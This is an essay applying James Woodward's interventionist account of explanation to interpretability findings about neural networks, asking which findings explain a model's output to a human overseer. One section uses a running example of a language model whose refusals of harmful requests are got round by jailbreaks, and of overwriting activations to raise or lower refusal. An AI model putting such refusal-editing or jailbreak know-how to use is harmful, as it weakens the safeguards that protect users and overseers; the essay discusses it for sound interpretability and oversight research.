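# Woodward's Interventionist Account of Explanation and Interpretability Findings: Which of Them Explain a Model's Output to a Human Overseer?

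## Woodward's account and the findings it is asked to judge

An overseer of an AI model is a person responsible for accepting, blocking, correcting or reporting what the model does. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and an engineer tells the overseer that one number inside the model is high for nearly every application the model refuses, including this one. The overseer must let the refusal stand, reverse it, or send the model back for repair. The engineer's finding may be accurate without showing whether the number helped cause the refusal. If it didn't, the model will still refuse the loan when an engineer forces the number down.

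The philosopher of science James Woodward has spent several decades on a theory that bears on cases like this. His first paper on explanation dates from 1979, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. The theory, called interventionism, holds that one thing explains another only if changing the first would, at least in principle, be a way of changing the second. An explanation must therefore support correct answers to questions about how the outcome would have differed if some factor had taken another value. Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or what-if questions for short. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) treats the ability to answer a range of them as both necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation. He developed the theory using examples from physics, biology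 and economics, and philosophers dispute how well it fits neural networks.

### What-if questions and the barometer

A heated gas illustrates what Woodward's theory requires of an explanation. Suppose a rigid, sealed container holds gas at 300 kelvin and a pressure of 100 kilopascals. Heating the gas to 360 kelvin raises the pressure to 120 kilopascals, as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts, because pressure is proportional to temperature at constant volume. The law also predicts that the pressure would have been 110 kilopascals if the heating had stopped at 330 kelvin, or 60 kilopascals at 360 kelvin if the container had been twice as large. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses a gas of this kind to argue that the explanation lies in the whole pattern of actual and hypothetical results, because the pattern shows what the pressure depends on.

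Under Carl Hempel's older and less demanding deductive-nomological model, explaining an outcome means deriving it from a law of nature and a statement of the starting conditions. In Wesley Salmon's well-known counterexample, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr. Jones regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the derivation is valid, but Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Under Woodward's theory, the argument is not an explanation, because it cites a condition whose absence would have made no difference.

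The barometer is a harder case because the irrelevant factor does correlate with the outcome. Suppose that in some region air pressure is the only cause of storms and the only thing that moves a particular barometer. The reading then predicts storms perfectly, and in one ordinary sense it is true that if the reading were rising, there would be no storm. Woodward calls this the passive interpretation. On the active interpretation, the sentence is about what would happen if something intervened to move the needle. Woodward imagines testing this by letting a random number generator pick a high or low reading, moving the dial there and nailing it in place, and repeating this many times. Whether a storm occurred would not depend on where the dial was set. Only active counterfactuals matter for explanation in Woodward's theory, so air pressure explains the storm and the barometer does not.

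The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation for the difference between observing a value and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when an observer finds that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x. Suppose that the pressure falls on one day in five and that a storm follows every fall. Then P(storm | reading = low) = 1, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.2, the share of stormy days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the two differ in such cases because the intervention breaks the link from the common cause to the reading, on which the correlation depended.

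### Four conditions on an intervention

An intervention is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Peter Menzies and Huw Price published an earlier theory in 1993 that relied on free human action instead. That condition is too weak, because an experimenter could freely choose to check the air pressure every morning and set a barometer's dial to match. Storms would still follow low readings, even though the dial does not cause them.

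Woodward, partly in joint work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, puts the conditions on the change itself and leaves the freedom of the experimenter out of it. Call the intervention I, the variable it changes X, and the outcome Y. In the encyclopedia entry's numbering the conditions are these:

- M1: I is the only cause of X. While the intervention lasts, nothing else moves X. A nail through the dial meets this condition; a hand that rests on the needle while air pressure goes on pushing it does not.
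- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because receiving a treatment gave them hope. The handing out of the drug then causes recovery, and the drug itself may do nothing.
- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who copies the air pressure onto the dial breaks this one, since the pressure causes both the setting and the storm.
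- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The exception in M4 matters in practice because a drug that cures people by killing a bacterium will change the number of bacteria, and this is not a flaw in the trial. In his 2000 version, Woodward states the requirement as a ban on correlation with other causes. His example of a breach is a trial in which the treated patients were much healthier than the untreated ones before treatment.

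The four conditions don't mention human beings, so a natural process can satisfy them, and nobody has to be able to carry out the change. The moon's gravity causes the tides although no one can move the moon. But the conditions refer to causes, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and critics have called manipulation theories circular for this reason. Woodward concedes that his theory does not reduce causation to anything else, but denies that it is viciously circular. To check that I is a proper intervention on X, an experimenter needs to know how I works and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. If that were required, we could learn nothing from drug trials.

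### The form of an explanation

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write every explanation in three lines:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first line gives the factors' actual values. The second is a generalization, g, that relates the factors to the outcome, and the third derives the outcome from the other two. Hempel could have accepted this outline, but Woodward sets different requirements for g. The generalization may have exceptions and need not be a law of nature, but it must still hold under at least some changes to the factors it names.

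Their example is a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertilizer X₂ that it receives, with U for unknown influences:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Suppose a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a₂ is half a centimetre per gram, and U is 5 centimetres. A plant that received 10 litres and 20 grams is then 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 centimetres tall. With 12 litres, it would have been 24 + 10 + 5 = 39 centimetres tall. The equation explains the height if adding two litres would actually have made the plant grow about four centimetres taller. If the equation only fits the records, perhaps because attentive gardeners water more and also choose better soil, it describes a pattern in the data but doesn't explain the height.

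Some changes do not test the equation. With two more litres of water and eight fewer grams of fertilizer, the equation gives 24 + 6 + 5 = 35 centimetres, the height the plant already had. A rule that the plant is always 35 centimetres tall would predict this result equally well. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore ask for testing interventions, changes under which the generalization predicts a different outcome from the actual one.

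The same arithmetic gives a measure of causal effect. The encyclopedia entry on manipulability defines the effect of a change in X as the value Y would take under one setting of X minus its value under the other, in the same background circumstances. For the two extra litres, that is 39 − 35 = 4 centimetres, since fertilizer and unknown influences cancel in the subtraction. Fertilizer would not cancel if water helped well-fertilized plants more than others. The effect of two litres would then vary with the amount of fertilizer, and any statement of it would have to specify the circumstances.

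### Invariance and depth

A relationship is invariant when it continues to hold while interventions change the variables in it. No relationship in these examples is invariant without limit. The plant equation, for instance, fails at 1,000 litres, where it predicts a height of just over 20 metres. On Woodward's account, the equation still explains within the range where it holds, even if nobody can say exactly where that range ends. He points out that Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down at very small distances.

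Woodward's account thus sets a threshold that a generalization must pass to explain anything, and above it ranks generalizations by the range of interventions under which they hold. The link between barometer and storm falls below the threshold because it fails under every intervention on the dial. It would still hold if the price of bread changed, but so would any accidental truth, so that kind of stability doesn't make it explanatory. Hooke's law, under which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, passes the threshold but has a rather narrow range, since it fails when the spring is stretched too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares it with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds across a far wider range of masses and distances.

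A relationship that holds over a wider range of changes gives a deeper explanation, because it lets a person answer more what-if questions about the same outcome. Woodward borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how a car's speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, and may need nothing more to drive at a given speed. This relationship explains the speed, but only shallowly, because a hill, a head wind, a different fuel or a worn part will disrupt it, and the driver can't work out from it what any of them would do. The engineering principles behind the engine hold through all these changes.

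Hitchcock and Woodward describe several ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. It may hold for more values of the same variable, or be less sensitive to how a variable gets its value. For example, an equation that predicts a plant's height from the total water it gets in a season may fail if most of the water is poured on the last day, or if a high-pressure hose damages the stem. An equation with a separate term for each week's water would cope better with uneven watering. Perhaps the most fundamental improvement, in their view, is to make a background condition a variable in the equation. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration near the surface of the earth. Newton's theory includes the planet's mass and radius, so it can also be used to calculate how long the fall would have taken on Mars.

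Two qualifications matter for the study of neural networks. First, the range over which a generalization holds must surround the actual case. Hitchcock and Woodward construct an altered version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer at a few chosen heights and wrong answers between them. They deny that it explains anything, however many heights are added. Second, applying to more systems does not make an explanation deeper. The 2023 encyclopedia entry gives the example of a circuit of nerve cells that occurs in only one kind of animal. A good explanation of the circuit's behaviour would become no deeper if many other animals turned out to have the same circuit, because we would learn nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. By the same reasoning, a finding that recurs in twenty AI models may be more useful to researchers than a finding about one, but it does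 not explain any single output more deeply.

The aims of depth and accuracy can also conflict, as Hitchcock and Woodward accept. A full theory of plant growth would include many more factors than water and fertilizer, yet the simple equation might predict heights better within the ordinary range.

### Neural networks and the methods for studying them

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights, combines the results, and passes on a single number, which is called the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs suit the task.

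Engineers with access to a network can read and overwrite every activation, so they have far more control over it than experimenters have over weather or plants. It is harder to know what an activation means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that single neurons and other obvious parts of a network often have no clean functional role. One neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, and information about a property may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the word in its usual working sense, to mean any meaningful piece of information that one can extract from the activations. A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many activations.

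A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the activations carry this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

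Feature attribution scores each part of the input (here called a "feature") for its contribution to one output. In the loan case, income might score high and postcode low. Some attribution methods alter the input and record how the output changes, while others take their scores from quantities inside the network, such as attention, the weight that a language model places on each earlier word as it processes the current one. Millière and Buckner warn against reading much into attention by itself, because researchers have switched off many of the components that compute it with little effect on performance.

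Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. For example, a model given "The capital of Germany is" will answer "Berlin". If it answers "Paris" after researchers copy in some activations from a run about France, those activations evidently carry information the model uses.

Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations to change the model's behaviour. For example, researchers who have found the direction for grammatical number can remove it or push the activations further along it.

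These methods yield correlational and interventional findings. A probe's accuracy is correlational because it rests on observing activations, inputs and outputs together without changing any of them. Patching and steering produce interventional findings, which rest on changing something and observing what follows. An attribution may be either, depending on how the method computes its scores. An interventional finding must still be checked against M1 through M4, because clumsily overwriting one activation may also disturb other causes of the output.

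### A toy network

A very small network shows the difference between the two kinds of finding. Its input z is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, so A = z and B = z. The output y copies B, so y = B, and no part of the network takes A as input.

| What the experimenter does | z | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
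| Sets B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show that a probe on A predicts y perfectly, but setting A to 0 does not change y. Setting B to 0 changes y whenever z is 1. When z is 0, B is already 0, so the intervention in the last row can't show whether B affects y. If z is 0 and 1 equally often, P(y = 1 | A = 1) = 1, while P(y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2. For B, both probabilities are 1. The input corresponds to the air pressure, and A to the barometer.

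Experimenters who intervene on this network can still mistake an effect of the input for evidence that A matters. Changing z from 1 to 0 changes both A and y, but the new input also reaches y through B. The change therefore violates M2 and is not an intervention on A with respect to y. It is a valid intervention on z, and it supports the claim that y depends on the input.

A better probe would not help either. Suppose a second network has the same two copies, but its output depends on A instead of B. Without intervention, the two networks produce identical values of z, A, B and y, so passive observation cannot distinguish them. The encyclopedia entry on manipulability gives an equivalent example in algebra. The first system of equations is Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. The second keeps the equation for Y but replaces the one for Z with Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. If a =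 2, b = 1 and c = 3, then d = 7, and in both systems raising X by one raises Z by seven. The two systems fit any set of observations equally well. But raising Y by one while holding X fixed raises Z by three in the first system and does not change Z in the second.

The toy network also has a shallow and a deeper explanation of its output. "The output equals the input" is true and still holds under interventions on z, so it explains the output. But like the rule about the gas pedal, it depends on the state of the machinery, and it fails when someone sets B directly. Together, B = z and y = B let us answer the same questions about the input, as well as questions about B.

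A is an indicator, a measured quantity that predicts an output whether or not it helps to cause it. The probe on A is therefore still useful to anyone who only needs warning that y will be 1, as long as the network stays the same. The engineer's finding about the refused loan may have been of this kind. To find out, the engineer would have to lower the number, leave the rest of the model alone, and see whether the model still refuses the loan.

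Suppose the refusal then turns into an approval. The finding has passed Woodward's test, but the overseer may still be unable to use it, because a number inside a network has no evident connection to anything in the application until someone works out what drives it. A finding can therefore be true of a model's causal workings without being usable by a person. This gap is widest for the most complete description, which would in principle write out an entire language model as a single enormous mathematical function. Given enough time to compute, a person could use that function to answer every what-if question about the model's inputs correctly, but Millière and Buckner judge such a description useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

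Woodward's critics have made this point more generally. If an explanation is better the more questions it answers, then the most detailed description should always be the best explanation, but scientists do not choose explanations that way. In later work, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation, Woodward argues that coarse variables can make fine ones redundant. For example, given the temperature and pressure of a gas, the motions of individual molecules add almost nothing to predictions of its large-scale behaviour. Only experiments on a network can establish whether it has coarse variables of this sort.

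## Philosophical arguments: does the account fit neural networks?

A trained network is a stranger object than a gas, a plant or a barometer, because engineers can rerun it as often as they like but disagree about what its parts are. Most of the philosophers and computer scientists who have applied Woodward's account to networks find that it fits, and they use it to distinguish methods that explain an output from methods that only point to something relevant. Critics doubt that engineers can make the kind of change to a network that the account requires, or that a calculation involves causes at all. They also object that the account doesn't specify which of a network's many variables an explanation should cite.

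### The rule behind a counterfactual

People often explain a model's decision by telling the person affected what would have changed it. Suppose a bank's model declines a loan to a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, and the bank says that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $35,000, with everything else the same. This correctly answers one what-if question. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, use this case to argue that one such answer, or even a list of them, is not enough. The bank's statement would be true whether the model ignored income until it reached $35,000 or would have accepted $34,000 from an applicant who also enrolled on an MBA. It therefore doesn't show how much each factor counted, what shape its effect had, or whether that effect depended on other factors. To provide this information, White and Garcez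 ask for an equation that relates the output to the inputs, along with counterfactual cases that follow from it.

Their own method, CLEAR, produces both. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted regression equation to the results. It then compares the equation's predictions with the model's outputs. In one example, a network trained on census data estimated a 0.26 probability that a certain person earned more than $50,000. CLEAR's equation predicted that changing the person's marital status to married would raise this to 0.61, and the network's actual output was 0.57. The error of 0.04 directly measures how well the equation predicts the effect of that change. The equation is an interventional finding, though it covers only changes to the model's inputs near this one case.

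The finding is also about the model, not about anyone's life. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, whose work White and Garcez discuss, showed that advice based on counterfactuals often fails because acting on one feature changes others. If the graduate takes a new job that pays $3,000 more, the number of years with the current employer drops to zero, and a model that also uses this number may still decline the loan. In terms of condition M2, changing jobs affects the decision by a route that does not go through income.

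Some bare counterfactuals do seem to explain, and Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI), offers a reason. Saying that a window would have survived if the baseball had been slower appears to explain why it broke, but saying that it would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier does not. The second claim may be just as true, since stronger gravity would have brought the ball down before it reached the window. When listeners hear the remark about speed, they supply, without noticing, the rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. With neural networks, they may supply the wrong rule. An image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who hears only that a red shovel would have prevented the mistake can't predict which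 other pictures will cause it.

Buijsman therefore puts a generalization at the centre of the definition. Call the model b, its actual input x₁, and the generalization G. Then G explains the output b(x₁) if two conditions hold, within some chosen margin of error:

G(x₁) = b(x₁)

G(x₂) = b(x₂) for at least one other input x₂, where b(x₂) ≠ b(x₁)

A decision tree that imitates the model usually passes, because its other branches give the outputs for other inputs. A saliency map, an attribution drawn as a picture, fails because it highlights the pixels that most affect the output without showing what the output would be if those pixels were different. Popular attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP also don't let the user choose the alternative output, which Buijsman requires. A person who asks why the model labelled a picture "banana" rather than "shovel" may need a different answer from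 one who asks why it chose "banana" rather than "lemon".

A method called LORE narrowly fails to qualify as explanatory on Woodward's account. For a refused loan, it might return the rule that the model denies loans to carless clerks under 26 with an income of 800, along with a separate counterfactual that an income above 900 would bring approval. Neither covers an income of 850. Buijsman rejects LORE because no single rule includes both the refusal and the approval. That seems too strict, since Buijsman accepts sets of extracted rules when several rules jointly cover the alternatives. Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement that a generalization hold in a range around the actual case gives a better reason for the verdict, because LORE's gap begins right at the applicant's own income.

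Buijsman's formula is too lenient. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns at least $35,000 and ignores everything else. The rule "the model approves car owners" satisfies the formula because it is right about a refused applicant who has neither the income nor a car, and about an approved applicant who has both. Yet giving the refused applicant a car, and changing nothing else, would not change the refusal. Woodward's own definition, which Buijsman quotes, excludes this rule because it requires G to be right about an intervention on the factor that G names. Similarly, a decision tree may imitate a model almost perfectly on past applicants and still rely on a factor that the model ignores, so its accuracy counts towards explanation only when someone has measured it on altered inputs.

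A method that fails the test can still be useful. Buijsman notes that if a saliency map for a tank classifier highlights the sky, people can see that something is wrong without a full explanation. Saliency maps also revealed that a classifier recognized tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers around them, because anglers like to photograph themselves holding their catch.

Buijsman uses the tench example to make a claim about depth that conflicts with Hitchcock and Woodward's view. The explanation is that the training data contained an irrelevant feature that correlated with the label, and relying on it was the easiest way for the network to become accurate. The same generalization explains why a hiring system rejects women for engineering jobs, and Buijsman counts this breadth across models as a source of depth. But Buijsman accepts that the hiring system has no influence on what the fish classifier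 does. The added depth comes instead from including the training data as a new variable, which lets us ask what this classifier would have done if the photographs had included tench without hands.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks whether counterfactual methods find causes, which is an easier task than explanation. Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or its probability, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. A method that changes one input and flips the model's output has therefore found a direct cause of that output. Baron distinguishes basic certification, which guarantees that everything a method reports is a cause, from complete certification, which guarantees that it reports all the causes. Baron concludes that the standard counterfactual methods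 give people causal information but can't be relied on to give all of it.

A method that looks for the smallest single changes that would reverse a decision can leave out one of the decision's causes. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income and savings, in thousands of dollars, subtracts 3 if the applicant lives in a certain suburb, and approves the loan at 81 or more. Sara lives in the suburb and has an income of 60 and savings of 20, so she scores 77. She would get the loan with four thousand dollars more in income or savings, but moving out of the suburb would raise her score only to 80. The method would therefore report income and savings and omit the suburb. The suburb is still a direct cause by Woodward's definition, because if Sara's income were 62 and her savings unchanged, she would score 79 inside the suburb and 82 outside it.

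Baron points out that completeness matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Sara can't tell from the list that her address counted against her. The bank's equation would show this, so her case also supports White and Garcez.

### Probes, interventions and the three rungs

All these arguments consider only the model's inputs and outputs. Millière and Buckner apply Woodward's ideas to the activations inside the model. They draw on a philosophical theory that sets three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a feature of the input. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe provides evidence only about whether the pattern carries the information, so testing the pattern's influence on behaviour requires an intervention.

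One technique they compare to Woodward's interventions, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a probe and then removes what the probe found. Suppose a probe reads grammatical number from an activation vector h along a direction w. Researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Every word's vector now has a zero in the direction the probe used, so the probe gives the same answer for every word. Another direction may also carry grammatical number, so the researchers train a second probe on the altered vectors, remove the direction it uses, and repeat. If the model then makes more mistakes, they infer that it was using grammatical number.

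Millière and Buckner liken this to breaking the link between one property and the network while leaving the rest of the mechanism intact. Condition M4 concerns whether the rest does stay intact. Suppose plural nouns are rarer than singular ones in the probe's training text. A direction that separates plural from singular nouns will then also partly separate rare from common ones, so the subtraction removes some information about both number and frequency. If the model made more mistakes afterwards, that would show that it used something along the removed directions, but researchers would need further tests to show that this was grammatical number.

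Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that claims often go beyond the experimental evidence in this way. They sort claims about networks onto the three rungs of Pearl's ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal.

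| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in a certain layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
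| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, would a certain change have produced a refusal? | The change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether it would do so on any other prompt |

An overseer who asks why a model produced a particular output is asking a counterfactual question, on the top rung of the causal ladder, and an average effect does not answer it. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and refuses 60 after researchers overwrite an activation. The edit may have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 40 harmful answers into refusals and 20 refusals into harmful answers. For a random one of the 60 prompts that the model originally answered, the chance that the edit would have produced a refusal is one in three in the first case and two in three in the second.

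Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. To evaluate such a claim by Pearl's three-step method, which they follow, an analyst infers the background conditions of the actual case, changes the variable in question, and works out the result with the background unchanged. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the analyst asks how it would have completed the sentence if the layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, changing the variable, because it comes without a model of the background.

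This is a serious problem in medicine, because doctors don't know everything about a patient that affected the outcome, and they can't give the same patient the same illness again without the drug. But the background of a network's run consists only of its input, its weights, its settings and any random numbers used to choose words. Engineers can record all of these and repeat the run with one activation changed. Apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, everything before the change will be the same and any later difference will result from the change, so the repeated run answers the counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues come close to conceding this, since the codebook for their survey of interpretability papers lists patching on a single prompt as a counterfactual method, and they describe when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question.

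Their pessimism is justified for questions about concepts. An overseer is more likely to ask whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as dangerous. Researchers can't rerun the model with that change until they have established which activations carry the recognition. If dangerous requests are also rudely worded in all the available examples, a direction for danger and a direction for rudeness will predict refusal equally well, and editing the activations along either may cause a refusal. Each rerun correctly shows the effect of changing certain activations, but not which concept they represent. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, no method can separate them without examples in which only one changes. Theorems on how many different descriptions can fit one network address the mathematical side of this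 problem.

The survey measured how often researchers word a finding more strongly than their method allows. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5 percent of the claims they could score. In a typical case, researchers patched some components and then wrote that they had found "the circuit" behind a behaviour.

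That percentage depends on how one reads ordinary words. The coding placed "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the property, and it did not lower a claim's rung for hedges such as "may". When Joshi and colleagues recoded the claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47 percent. Language models did the coding under human oversight, and they agreed only moderately about the wording (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The survey is fair evidence that readers of this literature can easily take a claim for more than it is, but it did not test whether the findings are true.

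### Whether attention weights can be changed surgically

The most direct attack on using Woodward's account for neural networks comes from Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They argue on Woodward's own terms that attention weights can't causally explain what a language model does. The weights in an attention layer lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the layer passes on a weighted average. If the words have the values h₁ to hₙ and the weights are α₁ to αₙ, the layer computes

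c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Researchers had often displayed the weights as heat maps, on the assumption that a heavily weighted word was a reason for the output.

Several papers tested that assumption in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble a model's attention weights at random without making it less accurate. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output unchanged, and found them. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, in some cases more than 90 percent of them, and the model performed as before.

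Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that a model did equally well with uniform attention weights, which made attention irrelevant. They also objected to changing the attention layer alone, because training shapes all the layers together. When they allowed only weights that a jointly trained model could produce, they could change the weights much less without changing the output.

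Grimsley and colleagues agree with the sceptics, but for a different reason. Woodward requires interventions to be surgical, and they take this to mean that every variable other than the target must stay the same. Attention is one part of a larger system and receives its input from a long series of earlier calculations. In their example diagram, a variable D affects H only through intermediate variables, so nobody can hold those constant, change D, and still see a change in H. They conclude that surgical intervention can't explain the relationship between D and H, and that causal explanations from attention are impossible in principle.

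This misreads the condition. M4 exempts causes that lie on the path from the target to the outcome, and Buijsman's footnote quoting Woodward's definition includes the same exemption. An experimenter may therefore set D, let the intermediate variables respond, and observe H. If everything else had to be held fixed, a drug that works by killing bacteria could never explain a recovery. Woodward does impose that requirement in his definition of a direct cause, which Baron quotes, but D is an indirect cause of H.

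The earlier layers do not prevent such an intervention either. A network computes in one direction, so overwriting the attention weights for a given word does not change anything computed before them, including the values h₁ to hₙ. The overwritten weights no longer depend on the input, as M1 requires.

A small calculation shows what the 2019 experiments can establish. In this example, three words have the values 2, −2 and 0, and the model approves a text when c, the attention-weighted sum of these values, is positive. Weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 give c = 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, and so do weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Swapping the first two of the original weights gives c = 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −0.8, so the model no longer approves the text. The attention weights therefore matter here, even though a search can find quite different weights that give the same result.

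Jain and Wallace searched for exactly such harmless changes. These changes are not testing interventions in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, and neither is giving the plant more water and less fertilizer so that its height stays the same. They also chose the new weights based on the values h₁ to hₙ, which affect the output by another route. That violates M3, as the experimenter does by copying the air pressure onto the barometer. Random scrambling has neither fault. When it makes no difference to the output, as it would if all three words had the value 2, researchers have answered a what-if question by showing that the weights didn't matter in that case.

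Grimsley and colleagues could have pointed to a real obstacle, which is that the attention weights must add up to 1. If one weight is lowered, another must rise, or the result is no longer an average. A claim about the effect of a single word's weight is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the other weights change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about training also holds if we read it as a point about which question to ask. Jain and Wallace's experiments address what would happen if someone overwrote the weights in this model. A user who looks at a heat map may instead be wondering what would have happened if training had taught the model to attend to other words.

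Grimsley and colleagues give another reason to abandon causal explanation in large networks. They write that it becomes impossible once a causal chain contains more relationships than a person can track. But a chain that nobody can follow may still be correct, and engineers can test each link. How much of the chain a person needs to understand depends on the decision they have to make.

### Calculation and cause

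Grimsley and colleagues recommend non-causal explanations instead of causal ones. One of their examples is the puzzle of the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. The explanation is mathematical. Such a walk requires that at most two of the areas have an odd number of bridges, and all four did.

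Buijsman has since raised a related objection to causal accounts, including the one in the 2022 paper. On this view, a neural network is a mathematical object, and its outputs follow from its inputs in the way that 12 follows from 7 + 5. Nothing causes 7 + 5 to be 12, so an explanation of a network's output wouldn't be causal either.

One reply is that an explanation can answer what-if questions without citing causes. The explanation of the bridge puzzle shows that with one more bridge between any two areas, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. Woodward allowed for such explanations in *Making Things Happen*. He mentions the argument that planetary orbits are stable because of the number of dimensions of space, and accepts that it may show what the stability depends on, although no one could intervene on the number of dimensions. If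 explanations of networks turn out to be mathematical, the what-if test will still apply to them.

Extending the test in this way creates a problem, because many true counterfactuals have nothing to do with causes. Baron gives the example that if 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself. Without interventions, we also lose the usual way to tell which of two quantities depends on the other. A flagpole's height and the sun's angle determine the length of the shadow, but we can equally well calculate the height from the shadow and the angle. In the world, the height explains the shadow. Buijsman observes that this reverses for an algorithm that calculates flagpole heights from shadows, because the shadow's length explains the algorithm's output.

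That reversal makes sense only if we are explaining a process that happens in a certain order. The formula is the same in both directions, but the program reads the shadow first and then produces the height. An engineer who changes the stored value for the shadow will change the height the program produces, but changing that height afterwards will not change the shadow value.

A network on paper is a mathematical function, but a run of it, such as the one in which a bank's model refused a loan, is a sequence of events in a computer. Someone could have overwritten the stored numbers during that run. An overseer asks about the run, so the causal account applies directly. Treating the explanation as mathematical gives the same answers to what-if questions, as long as the computer carries out the function correctly.

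### Which variables to cite

A harder objection concerns the choice of variables. Woodward uses the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. We could say that it pecked because the card was scarlet, or because the card was red. Both statements pass the basic test, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a green card. Woodward prefers "red" because it correctly implies that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson and other shades of red, whereas "scarlet" wrongly suggests that it would not. He calls the underlying requirement proportionality. The description of the cause should contain enough to show when the outcome would have been different, and no detail that could change without affecting the outcome.

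Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that this preference for wider coverage has no natural limit. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when it gets food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain. A variable called "something stimulating" could cover red cards and all of these, and it would separate every case in which the pigeon pecks from every case in which it doesn't. By the standard that favoured "red" over "scarlet", "the pigeon pecked because something stimulated it" should be an even better explanation, but it is plainly worse. If the account can't exclude such variables, it seems to rely on someone having chosen sensible ones beforehand.

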